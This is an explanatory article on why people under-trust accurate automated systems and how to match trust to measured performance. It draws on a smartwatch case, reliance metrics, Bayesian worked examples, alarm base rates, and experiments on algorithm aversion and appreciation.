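# Under-trust in automated systems: why people dismiss correct machine outputs, and how trust can be matched to measured performance

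## What it means to trust a machine less than its record warrants

Under-trust in an automated system means believing it is less likely to be right than its checked results show. It can lead people to ignore a true alarm, overrule a correct diagnosis or switch off a device that would have helped them. The subject grew out of research on pilots and plant operators and now covers anyone who gets advice from an AI system. The opposite error is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. The two errors are hard to treat separately because a change that makes people accept more correct outputs can also make them accept more wrong ones.

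Amanda Faulkner, a New Zealand psychiatrist, dismissed correct heart rate readings from her Apple Watch. 1News (2025) reported that Faulkner, then 51, bought the watch after years of using her husband's, and concluded that it was faulty when it showed a resting heart rate she thought too high. She was fit, and according to Hawke's Bay Today she and her husband had recently been hiking in Australia. The watch then flagged outliers in her readings every morning and her heart rate climbed above 90 beats a minute, but she "kept on ignoring it". When she saw her GP, the GP sent her to the emergency department, and within four hours she was diagnosed with acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The watch does not test for leukaemia, but it had correctly reported an unusually high heart rate. After treatment she is in remission, according to MacRumors' *'I Wouldn't Be Talking to You'*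 (2026).

### Trust, reliance and measured competence

Trust is a user's belief about how likely a system is to be right or do its job. Reliance is whether the user accepts the output, rejects it or uses part of it. Measured competence is how often the system is right on a stated kind of case, found by checking its outputs against outcomes. Under-trust is trust below measured competence. Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting a correct output, and over-reliance is accepting a wrong one. Faulkner under-relied. It is harder to say whether she under-trusted, because that depends on how often such readings are right in fit people of her age, and she didn't have that figure.

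Some researchers define trust more broadly than a belief about how often a system is right. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), an influential review, Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. The narrower definition has the practical advantage that researchers can express the belief as a percentage and compare it with the system's hit rate.

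People do not always rely on automation they trust, and they sometimes rely on advice they do not trust. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option available. A person can also trust an adviser in general but think it is wrong on a particular occasion. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), which leaves about 82% of the variation in their behaviour unexplained.

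### Disuse, and how it differs from distrust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified human interaction with automation as use, misuse, disuse or abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

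Unlike the other categories, abuse is something designers and managers do. They automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result, and leave the operator whatever tasks remain. A hospital would do this if it bought a monitor whose alarm sounds mostly for healthy patients and left the nurses to cope. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace many of them to designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition was. So when a nurse stops responding to the monitor, the fault may lie with the designers or managers.

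Lee and See use "distrust" to mean trust that falls short of what the automation can do, which is the same as under-trust. Distrust often leads to disuse, but disuse has other causes. Suppose two mill operators leave a controller off, one because they believe it ruins batches, and the other because it takes ten minutes to set up for a five-minute job, even though they think it is excellent. A log of the controller's running hours would look the same for both. Evidence of its good record might change the first operator's habits, but it would not help the second, who needs a faster start-up.

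### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe well-placed trust by three properties. One of these, calibration, is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. If a system is right in 90% of cases but its user believes it is right in only 60%, the user's trust is badly calibrated because it is too low.

Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose a translation program gets 98% of restaurant menus right and 55% of legal contracts. A user who expects it to get 76% of each right is almost perfectly calibrated on average across an equal mix of the two. But that average hides the user's under-trust of 22 points on menus and over-trust of 21 points on contracts.

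Specificity is the degree to which trust depends on the particular function or moment. If a driver finds the lane-keeping aid erratic and switches off the emergency braking as well, the driver's trust has low functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the machine's capability changes from one situation to the next. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err on snow. Experienced photographers override it there and leave it alone elsewhere.

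The photographers are also showing discrimination, the ability to tell a system's right outputs from its wrong ones case by case. People who trust automation more readily may be better at this than sceptics. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of readiness to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

### Scoring people who answer first and then see the machine's answer

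To observe under-reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have answered alone. They therefore usually ask for a first answer, show the machine's advice and let the person revise. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight outcomes. The invented counts below describe one person judging 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from a machine that is right on 80 of them.

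| First answer | Machine's advice | Final answer | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Both right, answer kept | 50 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Person abandons a shared right answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Person switches to correct advice | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Person resists wrong advice | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 3 |
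| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong, answer kept | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Person escapes a shared error | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four rows in which the first answer and the advice agree. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on their own judgement. If the final answer is different, it is doubtful that "reliance" describes what happened. The remaining 40 cases yield two measures.

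*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person switches to the machine's advice, out of all cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. With 9 switches and 21 failures to switch, it is 9 ÷ (9 + 21) = 30%.

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who began right resists wrong advice: 7 ÷ (7 + 3) = 70%.

A perfect score is 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues expect almost nobody to reach it, because some machine errors follow no pattern a person could spot.

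This person switched answers on 9 of the 30 occasions when the advice was right and on 3 of the 10 when it was wrong, which is 30% both times. Someone who switched at random could score the same. The person rejected 70% of the wrong advice because they were generally reluctant to switch, and there is no sign that they could tell right advice from wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Participants who saw only the advice switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time (their relative AI reliance) and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time (their relative self-reliance). The researchers took the higher figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it also means that participants followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. A second group also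 saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), and their relative self-reliance was 69.5%, not significantly different from the first group's. Average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so the difference in behaviour would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone.

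### Why acceptance and override rates measure neither failure

The person in the invented table ends up agreeing with the machine on 72 cases and overriding it on 28, an acceptance rate of 72%, and gets 66 answers right. Two colleagues who faced the same cases, gave the same first answers and also switched to the machine's answer 12 times each would have the same acceptance rate, but their scores could differ widely. A colleague who switched only when the advice was right would finish with 72 correct answers. One who switched on all ten cases where wrong advice contradicted a right first answer, and switched to correct advice only twice, would finish with 52.

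Accuracy also doesn't show whether a person can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Someone who accepted every output would get 80 right, more than any of the three, without catching a single error. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, make the general point that the same gain in accuracy can come from following correct advice more often or from telling right advice from wrong. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI's help. When the display showed that the AI's assessments from the photographs and from the specifications agreed, participants followed its advice more but were no better at telling whether it was right. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments matched.

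A single rate can rise while people get worse at either following correct advice or resisting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to correct advice more often with explanations that included examples than with explanations that listed influential features. But they resisted wrong advice less often with examples than with no explanation.

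### When rejecting a correct output is reasonable

Both Schemmer measures score people by outcomes. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and consider it a poor standard, because nobody knows the outcome when making the choice. In their example, two loan applications have identical details and the same AI recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the AI was appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, though no one could have told them apart.

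Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance, which means judging a person's choice by whether the AI could be *expected* to do better than the person. If a person is historically right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, an unsure person who follows the AI has chosen well, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. By the same reasoning, a specialist who is right on 95% of a certain kind of case, working with a system that is right on 70%, does well to keep her own answer when she has nothing else to go on, even though she will sometimes reject correct advice.

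In the hotel-review study, the AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers deliberately showed participants equal numbers of its right and wrong outputs. The advice they saw was therefore right only half the time, on questions with two possible answers. The researchers also gave them no figure for the AI's accuracy. Participants missed about 70% of their chances to switch to correct advice, which is under-reliance by definition. But this is weak evidence of under-trust, because advice no better than a coin toss deserved little trust.

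Faulkner's first dismissal also looks defensible. Joshua Copeland, a cardiologist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that patients had come to him with alerts from wearable devices that more sophisticated tools did not confirm, and the American Heart Association advises people who get an alert to confirm it with an electrocardiogram. A healthy person with a new gadget and one odd reading has some reason to suspect the gadget. Her later dismissals are harder to defend, although a faulty sensor can also repeat the same error every morning. Wearing her husband's watch for a few minutes would have helped her tell whether her own was faulty. How much weight she should have given each alert can be calculated, and it depends on how common false alerts are.

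Strategy grading also has a weakness, because someone has to supply the expectation. If it comes from the user's own beliefs, a person who badly underestimates a system will count as reasonable every time they reject it. Fok and Weld concede that poor estimates of relative accuracy can reduce the combined performance of person and machine. The user's belief therefore needs to be checked against the system's measured competence over a series of cases, since one rejected output cannot establish under-trust, however harmful the rejection was.

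### How inconsistently studies measure reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured it through behaviour. Sixteen reported plain accuracy, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, whether or not it was right. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance under that name, though ten reported relative AI reliance, which measures much the same thing. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, so this evidence covers very few professionals.

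Studies also label the same behaviour differently. Raees and Papangelis sort them into three groups. Ten use a "traditional" view based only on the advice and the final decision, ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, and two use a "dominance" view based on whether the technology pulls people towards better or worse decisions. When a person starts with a wrong answer and adopts the AI's correct advice, this is "appropriate reliance" on the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" for Schemmer and colleagues and "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view. When the person and the AI are both wrong and the person changes nothing, this is over-reliance on the traditional view, even though the AI did not alter the answer, while Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out.

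Studies that use the term "under-reliance" can still calculate its rate differently. The person in the invented table rejected correct advice 21 times, which is 26% of all 80 cases in which the advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis's formula for under-reliance divides by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 52.5%. Dividing by the 30 cases in which the person began wrong and the advice was right gives 70%. Under-reliance rates from two experiments are comparable only if the researchers divided by the same category of cases.

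## How much weight a machine's output deserves

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The person gets 80 right and the machine 90, and their errors are independent, so the machine is no more or less likely to fail on the questions the person gets wrong. Both are right on 72 questions (0.8 × 0.9 × 100) and both are wrong on 2. They disagree on the remaining 26, where the machine is right 18 times and the person 8 times. So the machine is right on 90% of all the questions but only 69% of the ones they disagree on.

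A machine's overall accuracy overstates how often it is right when it disagrees with a person, because most of its correct answers are ones the person also reached. Those 72 agreements raise its score but don't help decide whom to believe when the answers differ. The overstatement grows as the person becomes more accurate. Against someone who is also right 90% of the time, the machine would be right in half of the disagreements, and against someone who is right 95% of the time, in 32%.

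The person's final accuracy depends on how they handle the 26 disagreements.

| What the person does when the answers differ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 80% |
| Splits the disagreements evenly, as by tossing a coin | 85% |
| Follows the machine nine times in ten, at random | 89% |
| Always follows the machine | 90% |
| Always picks the right side | 98% |

A 69% chance is still better than even, so a person with no other information should follow the machine every time. Following it only nine times in ten, to allow for its 10% error rate, lowers accuracy by a percentage point because the person doesn't know which tenth to reject.

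People can do worse with an accurate aid than they would by copying it. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran three experiments in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, helped by an aid they knew to be 93% accurate. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. The gap between their aided accuracy and the aid's own was statistically significant in two of the experiments and just short of significance in the third. Of the seven strategies the researchers modelled, deferring to the aid on a random 93% of trials came closest to the participants' overall performance. It didn't match the detailed pattern of their answers, so they were probably using a different strategy that worked about equally poorly.

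### How much a person can add

A person who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 90% of the time could reach 98% together only if the person always knew which of them was right when they disagreed. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a more realistic ceiling. It models the person and the aid as two imperfect detectors with independent errors. The person's evidence varies in strength, and they keep their own answer against the aid only when that evidence is strong enough. For this pair, the paper's formula gives a best joint accuracy of about 92%, if yes and no are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

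A person and an aid gain most from working together when they are about equally good. If each is right 69% of the time, together they could reach about 74%. But if the aid is right 84% of the time, adding the same person's judgment could raise accuracy only to about 85%. Under-trust therefore does much more harm with some machines than others. Someone who gives too little weight to a weak aid performs about as well as they would have alone and loses almost nothing. When the aid is much better than the person, the same reluctance can make the pair much less accurate than the aid alone. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found the largest shortfalls from the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest.

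All these figures assume independent errors, which is often unrealistic, since a blurred image can mislead both a person and a machine. Suppose they are both wrong on 8 of the 100 questions, with the same overall accuracies. They now disagree on only 14 questions, and the machine is right on 12 of them, or 86%. Even a person who picked the right side in every disagreement would answer only 92% of the questions correctly. A user who has tallied how past disagreements turned out doesn't need to assume independence, because the tally shows how often the machine was right when the two disagreed.

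### Combining two opinions in odds

A person who is right 80% of the time is surer of some answers than others, so they need a way to combine the machine's output with how sure they are in each case. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where an 80% chance is 4 to 1 and a 90% chance is 9 to 1. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, a person multiplies their starting odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is the probability of that evidence if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no.

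A doctor is 80% sure that a patient does not have pneumonia, so the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4. A machine then flags the patient. It flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, so the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10 = 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 4, or a 69% chance of pneumonia. The machine's success rate in the disagreements above is also 69%, by the same arithmetic.

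Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, which makes it possible to attach a weight to each source. The economist David Grether introduced this form in 1980 to describe how people depart from Bayes' theorem:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the machine's output)

When *b* and *d* are both 1, the rule is Bayes' theorem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to define two errors. In automation neglect, *b* is smaller than *d*, so the person underweights the machine's evidence relative to their own. In automation bias, *b* is larger than *d*. If the doctor gives her own evidence full weight but the machine's only half (*b* = 0.5), the likelihood ratio of 9 shrinks to its square root, 3. She ends at odds of 3 to 4, or 43%, and still thinks the patient probably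 doesn't have pneumonia. With *b* = 2, she would end at 81 to 4, or 95%. If both weights were 0.5, she would be too unsure but would not favour either source.

A low *b* can come from under-trust. A doctor who wrongly believes that the machine is right only 75% of the time will use a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 9, as if *b* were 0.5. But another doctor might know that the true figure is 90% and still update too little. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that either explanation fits the weights. Publishing the machine's accuracy could help the first doctor but would tell the second nothing new.

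Kovach and colleagues asked 377 people to judge whether the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. From 60,252 pairs of judgements, they estimated that participants gave a weight of 0.51 to the AI's advice and 0.78 to their own first belief. This gap and the one Agarwal and colleagues estimated in radiologists (0.26 against 0.88) are both examples of automation neglect.

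These averages don't describe what a typical person does with a typical piece of advice. In Kovach and colleagues' data, people didn't change their belief at all 78.6% of the time. They moved most when the AI contradicted a belief they had been nearly certain of, which is where Grether's rule predicts the smallest movement in percentage points. Two other rules the researchers tried predicted the final beliefs better. The weights are useful for identifying which source got too little influence overall, but a weight of 0.51 doesn't mean that people responded partially to every recommendation.

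### When the machine has used the same evidence

Multiplying odds is correct only if the two sources are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose that, starting from even odds, a doctor looks at an X-ray and thinks there is a 70% chance of pneumonia. The machine's output, taken alone, implies 80%. If the two rest on separate evidence, the combined odds are 7/3 × 4, a little over 9 to 1, or about 90%. But if the machine's estimate already takes account of everything the doctor noticed, the right answer is 80%, and she would count her own evidence twice by going to 90%. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect, and other economists call its usual form correlation neglect.

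Someone who makes this mistake but also gives the machine's output half weight would end at 82%, close to the correct 80%. So a cautious response to advice can be roughly right for a bad reason. A researcher who assumes that the person's judgment and the machine's output are independent may also conclude that the person neglected the advice, when the person sensibly allowed for overlap between the two.

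Underweighting a machine's output is fairly harmless by itself. If a person gives their own evidence its proper weight and the machine's too little, their belief moves in the right direction but not far enough. Their decision either stays what it would have been without the machine or changes to the one correct updating would have produced. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a person is never worse off, in expectation, for having seen the output, though they lose some of the benefit, which can be a serious loss. A person who overweights the machine has no such guarantee, because their belief can move further than the evidence justifies.

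Treating two estimates as independent when they rest on the same evidence can move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose a disease affects 10% of the patients who have a certain scan. A doctor studies a shadow on one patient's scan and puts the risk at 50%. An AI puts it at 30% from the same scan. If the doctor treats the AI's estimate as new evidence, she will reason that 30% is well above the usual 10%, and multiplying the odds will raise her estimate to 79%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and is lower than hers, so any change she makes should be downward.

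Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when giving someone an AI's output does more harm than good. They split the effect into the value of the information that is new to the person, minus a penalty for how badly the person uses the output. They then model the world as a large set of equally informative clues, some held by the person and some by the AI. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and the person in the model ignores it completely.

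If the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, the AI's output always helps them. Above one half, the AI helps only if it is strong enough, and a weaker one makes the person less accurate. For example, suppose the person's clues carry as much information as their starting knowledge, and the AI has half as many clues as the person. Without the AI, the person's average squared error is 0.5 on the model's scale. The AI reduces it to 0.448 at 30% overlap but raises it to 0.528 at 80%. The one-half boundary assumes simplified clues and a person who makes no allowance for overlap, so it shouldn't be applied as a threshold in a hospital. It is safer to conclude that two AI systems with identical accuracy can have opposite effects on the same user.

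An accuracy figure alone doesn't tell a user how far to shift their judgment toward the machine's. Kovach and colleagues gave about half of their participants the AI's overall accuracy and its error rates for people over and under 21. Even a perfect statistician in that group could not have calculated the correct final belief without assuming that the AI's errors were independent of their own, because the figures don't show how often the AI errs on faces that look to that participant like the one on the screen. The user also needs to know what information the machine had, or to have a record of cases that the user and the machine judged separately.

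### What an alarm means when the event is rare

The same arithmetic applies to alarms, where the starting odds are very low. An alarm might detect 90% of events (its sensitivity) and stay silent in 95% of cases without one (its specificity), for an event that occurs in 1% of cases. Of 10,000 cases, 100 involve the event, and the alarm sounds for 90 of them. It also sounds for 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. So 90 of 585 alarms are true, a positive predictive value of about 15%. The alarm's likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18, so it raises the odds of an event from 1:99 to 18:99.

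Many people expect a figure much closer to 90%. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* illustrates the mistake with a blood test for prostate cancer. About 86% of men with the cancer test positive, so a man who tests positive may seem almost certain to have it. This confuses the chance of a positive result given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive result. A user who makes that mistake and then sees that most alarms are false may decide that the device is broken even though it is performing as specified.

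An alarm's predictive value depends on both the alarm and the setting in which it is used. *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence* gives the example of a depression questionnaire with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. If 10% of the people who take it are depressed, 40% of positive results are correct. If 45% are depressed, about 83% are correct. Similarly, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

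Often the person also has their own evidence, such as an image that looks more or less suspicious. An alarm should then lower how suspicious the image has to look before they act, and silence should raise it. Meyer and Kuchar show that the right gap between these two standards depends only on how often the alarm sounds for true events and for non-events. The person's skill and how serious each kind of error is shift both standards but not the gap between them. In the 1% example, an alarm multiplies the odds of a true event by 18 and silence divides them by 9.5, so the person should require evidence 171 times as strong (in likelihood ratio) after silence as after an alarm. In most of the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people shifted their standard in the right direction, but by too little.

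### When a probably false alarm still deserves a response

The user has to compare the chance that an alarm is true with the harm of acting on a false alarm and the harm of ignoring a true one. A 40% chance of a serious illness can be ample reason to act. *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence* is therefore too quick to comment that, given the questionnaire's 40% predictive value, a clinician could be forgiven for not wanting to be influenced by it.

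If a miss is *k* times as bad as a needless response, responding is right whenever the chance of a true event is above 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the same reasoning to a man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy. If he would have one at a 20% risk of cancer but not below that, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For the alarm with 90 true and 495 false soundings, the break-even value of *k* is 495 ÷ 90 = 5.5. Anyone for whom a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless response should act on every alarm, even though about 85% of them are false.

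The same harms determine whether the alarm is worth acting on. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines a test's net benefit as its true positives minus its false positives, with each false positive scaled down by the ratio of harms. In 10,000 cases, the alarm catches 90 events and raises 495 false alarms. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a needless response, the net benefit is 90 − 49.5, equivalent to catching about 40 events with no false alarms. If a miss is only three times as harmful, the net benefit is 90 − 165, or −75, so a nurse would do better to ignore the alarm, and doing so would not be under-trust.

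The probability needed to justify a response depends on the response. A 15% chance may be too low to justify surgery but more than high enough to justify a second measurement that takes two minutes. When an event is rare, an independent second opinion can greatly change its estimated probability. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. Flags from both raise it to 83.1% if their errors are independent.

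Amanda Faulkner's repeated heart rate readings all came from one watch, so they could not independently confirm each other. But checking her pulse by hand would have required almost no effort, so even a small chance that the readings were right was enough to justify it.

### When private information justifies an override

The best reason to overrule a machine that is usually right is knowing something relevant that it was not given. Agarwal and colleagues give an example from radiology. A pale patch on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation, but if the patient has had no cough, cancer becomes more likely. The AI in their experiment worked from the X-ray alone, while radiologists normally also have the patient's history.

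The radiologists had patient histories that the AI lacked, and this extra information had some value. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the radiologists' judgements and the AI's would score 0.88 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 0.85 for the AI alone. The measure is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. The gain is modest, so the extra information could not have justified overruling the AI as a general rule.

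How strong a private fact must be to justify overriding a machine depends on the machine's accuracy. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, both mistakes are equally bad, and a machine that is right 90% of the time answers yes. The odds of yes are then 9 to 1. If the person knows a fact that is five times as common in "no" cases as in "yes" cases, the odds fall to 9 to 5, and yes is still the better answer at 64%. If the fact is twenty times as common in "no" cases, the odds fall to 9 to 20, and the person should override the machine. The break-even ratio is 9, and it rises with the machine's accuracy. For a machine that is right 99% of the time, the ratio is 99, and many true and relevant observations are weaker evidence than that.

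Overriding a machine selectively can work well when the person knows which cases they judge better than it does. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time, is a nurse who knows half of the patients personally. She is right about 98% of those and 62% of the rest, while the machine is right 90% of the time in both groups. If she keeps her own answer for the patients she knows and follows the machine for the others, she will be right 94% of the time, more often than either would be alone. Among the patients she knows, she will reject about one correct output for every five wrong ones, and she couldn't avoid rejecting those correct outputs without accepting more wrong ones.

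Any such argument depends on the information being private, and the user may be wrong about that. Amin and colleagues describe a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes account of the key test results, and counts them again. A doctor who overrides an AI because of a reassuring blood test makes this mistake if the AI had the same test and recommended treatment anyway. Before overriding the machine because of a fact, the user has to find out whether that fact was among its inputs, which can change over time. If the hospital connects patient histories to the X-ray system next year, the machine's estimate will already include the missing cough, and a radiologist who keeps adjusting for it will be counting it twice.

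## Laboratory experiments on taking advice from machines

People may give a machine's output less weight than it deserves, even when they could work out the right weight. Experiments can measure this gap because the researchers know the right answers and control what participants learn about the machine. The best-known result is that people become less willing to rely on a statistical model after watching it make mistakes, even if they have watched a person make bigger ones.

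### Choosing a forecaster after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played MBA admissions officers. They read real applicants' details, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast each applicant's percentile rank among classmates. The ranking combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and career success two years after graduation. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. They told participants that the model was sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts".

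The practice stage then differed across four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants, each followed by the applicant's true percentile. A second group made their own forecasts and saw the true percentiles. A third did both, and a control group skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Participants had to make one choice for all ten applicants and could not average the two forecasts.

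The other experiments changed the task, the payment rule or the human alternative. In Study 2 everyone saw both the model's results and their own. In Study 4 people chose between the model and an earlier participant.

| Study | Participants | What they forecast | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students' percentiles | Oneself | 22.1 | 26.6 |
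| 2 | 206 | MBA students' percentiles | Oneself | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410 | US states' ranks by airline passengers | Oneself | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | 1,036 | US states' ranks by airline passengers | Oneself | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 354 | MBA students' percentiles | Another participant | 22.0 | 26.6 |

In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. Seeing the human's results did not significantly reduce the choice of the human. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 610 (83%) saw the model do better on average, yet people who saw both were among the least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues then compared only the participants who had seen the model outperform the human with those who had never seen its results. The first group still chose the model significantly less often in three of the four studies,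 but not in Study 3a (p = 0.11). The researchers ran Study 3b, a larger repeat of 3a, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

Confidence ratings partly explain this. In Study 1, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.04 to 3.17 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen it perform gave ratings of 2.49 to 2.63. Confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.47 and 2.70 whatever they had seen. So after seeing the model perform in the practice stage, people were about as confident in it as in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in both chose their own forecasts, which suggests that they wanted the model to be clearly better before they would rely on it.

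It was reasonable for anyone who expected near-perfect forecasts to lose some confidence in the model after watching it miss by 23 percentiles on average. The mistake was to choose the worse forecaster, which is easy to do in the MBA task. Judging by the average bonuses, the model's forecasts fell within 5 percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time, and the participants' about 14%. Over 15 practice applicants, that is two or three accurate forecasts for the model and about two for the participant. Of the 90 people in Study 1 who saw both sets of forecasts, 29 did not see the model do better.

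The airline task is better evidence of under-trust. The model's errors were about half the size of the participants', and of the 99 people in Study 3a who saw both their own results and the model's, 92 saw the model do better. Even so, seeing the model perform made people less likely to use it.

### When people give an algorithm more weight than a person

Logg, Minson and Moore reported an apparently opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants estimated a quantity, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, then saw advice and could revise their estimate. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice. Lay people moved further when they thought the advice came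 from an algorithm.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants did not see the algorithm make errors before they used it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in the human forecaster.

The measures differ too. If someone moves 40% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate, a weight-of-advice study counts that as substantial use. If the same person had to choose between the two estimates, they might well choose their own, and a study using that choice would record a rejection. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a later paper by Dietvorst's team, found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, so the all-or-nothing choice probably accounts for some of the aversion.

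People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it is compared with. Logg and colleagues mostly compared it with another adviser, and the preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though this compares results from two separate experiments.

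People can show appreciation in this sense and still under-trust the algorithm. Comparing two labels shows which adviser people give more weight, but they may give both too little. If an algorithm's estimate should get a weight of 0.8 and a stranger's should get 0.5, a person who gives them 0.4 and 0.3 "appreciates" the algorithm but gives it only half the weight it should get. Logg and colleagues found the clearest harm among professionals who make forecasts regularly. These professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

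### Testing a reconciliation on 163 studies

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, proposed that the conflicting results depend on the task. On their account, people prefer a human unless they think both that AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't call for attention to an individual's circumstances. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI because they feel that medical decisions should take account of them as individuals.

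The researchers tested this in a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. The table gives the results with tasks split at the median on both conditions. The preference is in standard deviations, and a positive number means people preferred AI. The last column is the range expected to contain the true effect in 80% of new studies of that type.

| Is AI seen as capable? | Does the task seem to need personalisation? | Average preference | 80% range for a new study |
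|---|---|---|---|
| More | Less | +0.20 | −0.26 to +0.66 |
| More | More | −0.36 | −0.88 to +0.15 |
| Less | More | −0.40 | −1.15 to +0.35 |
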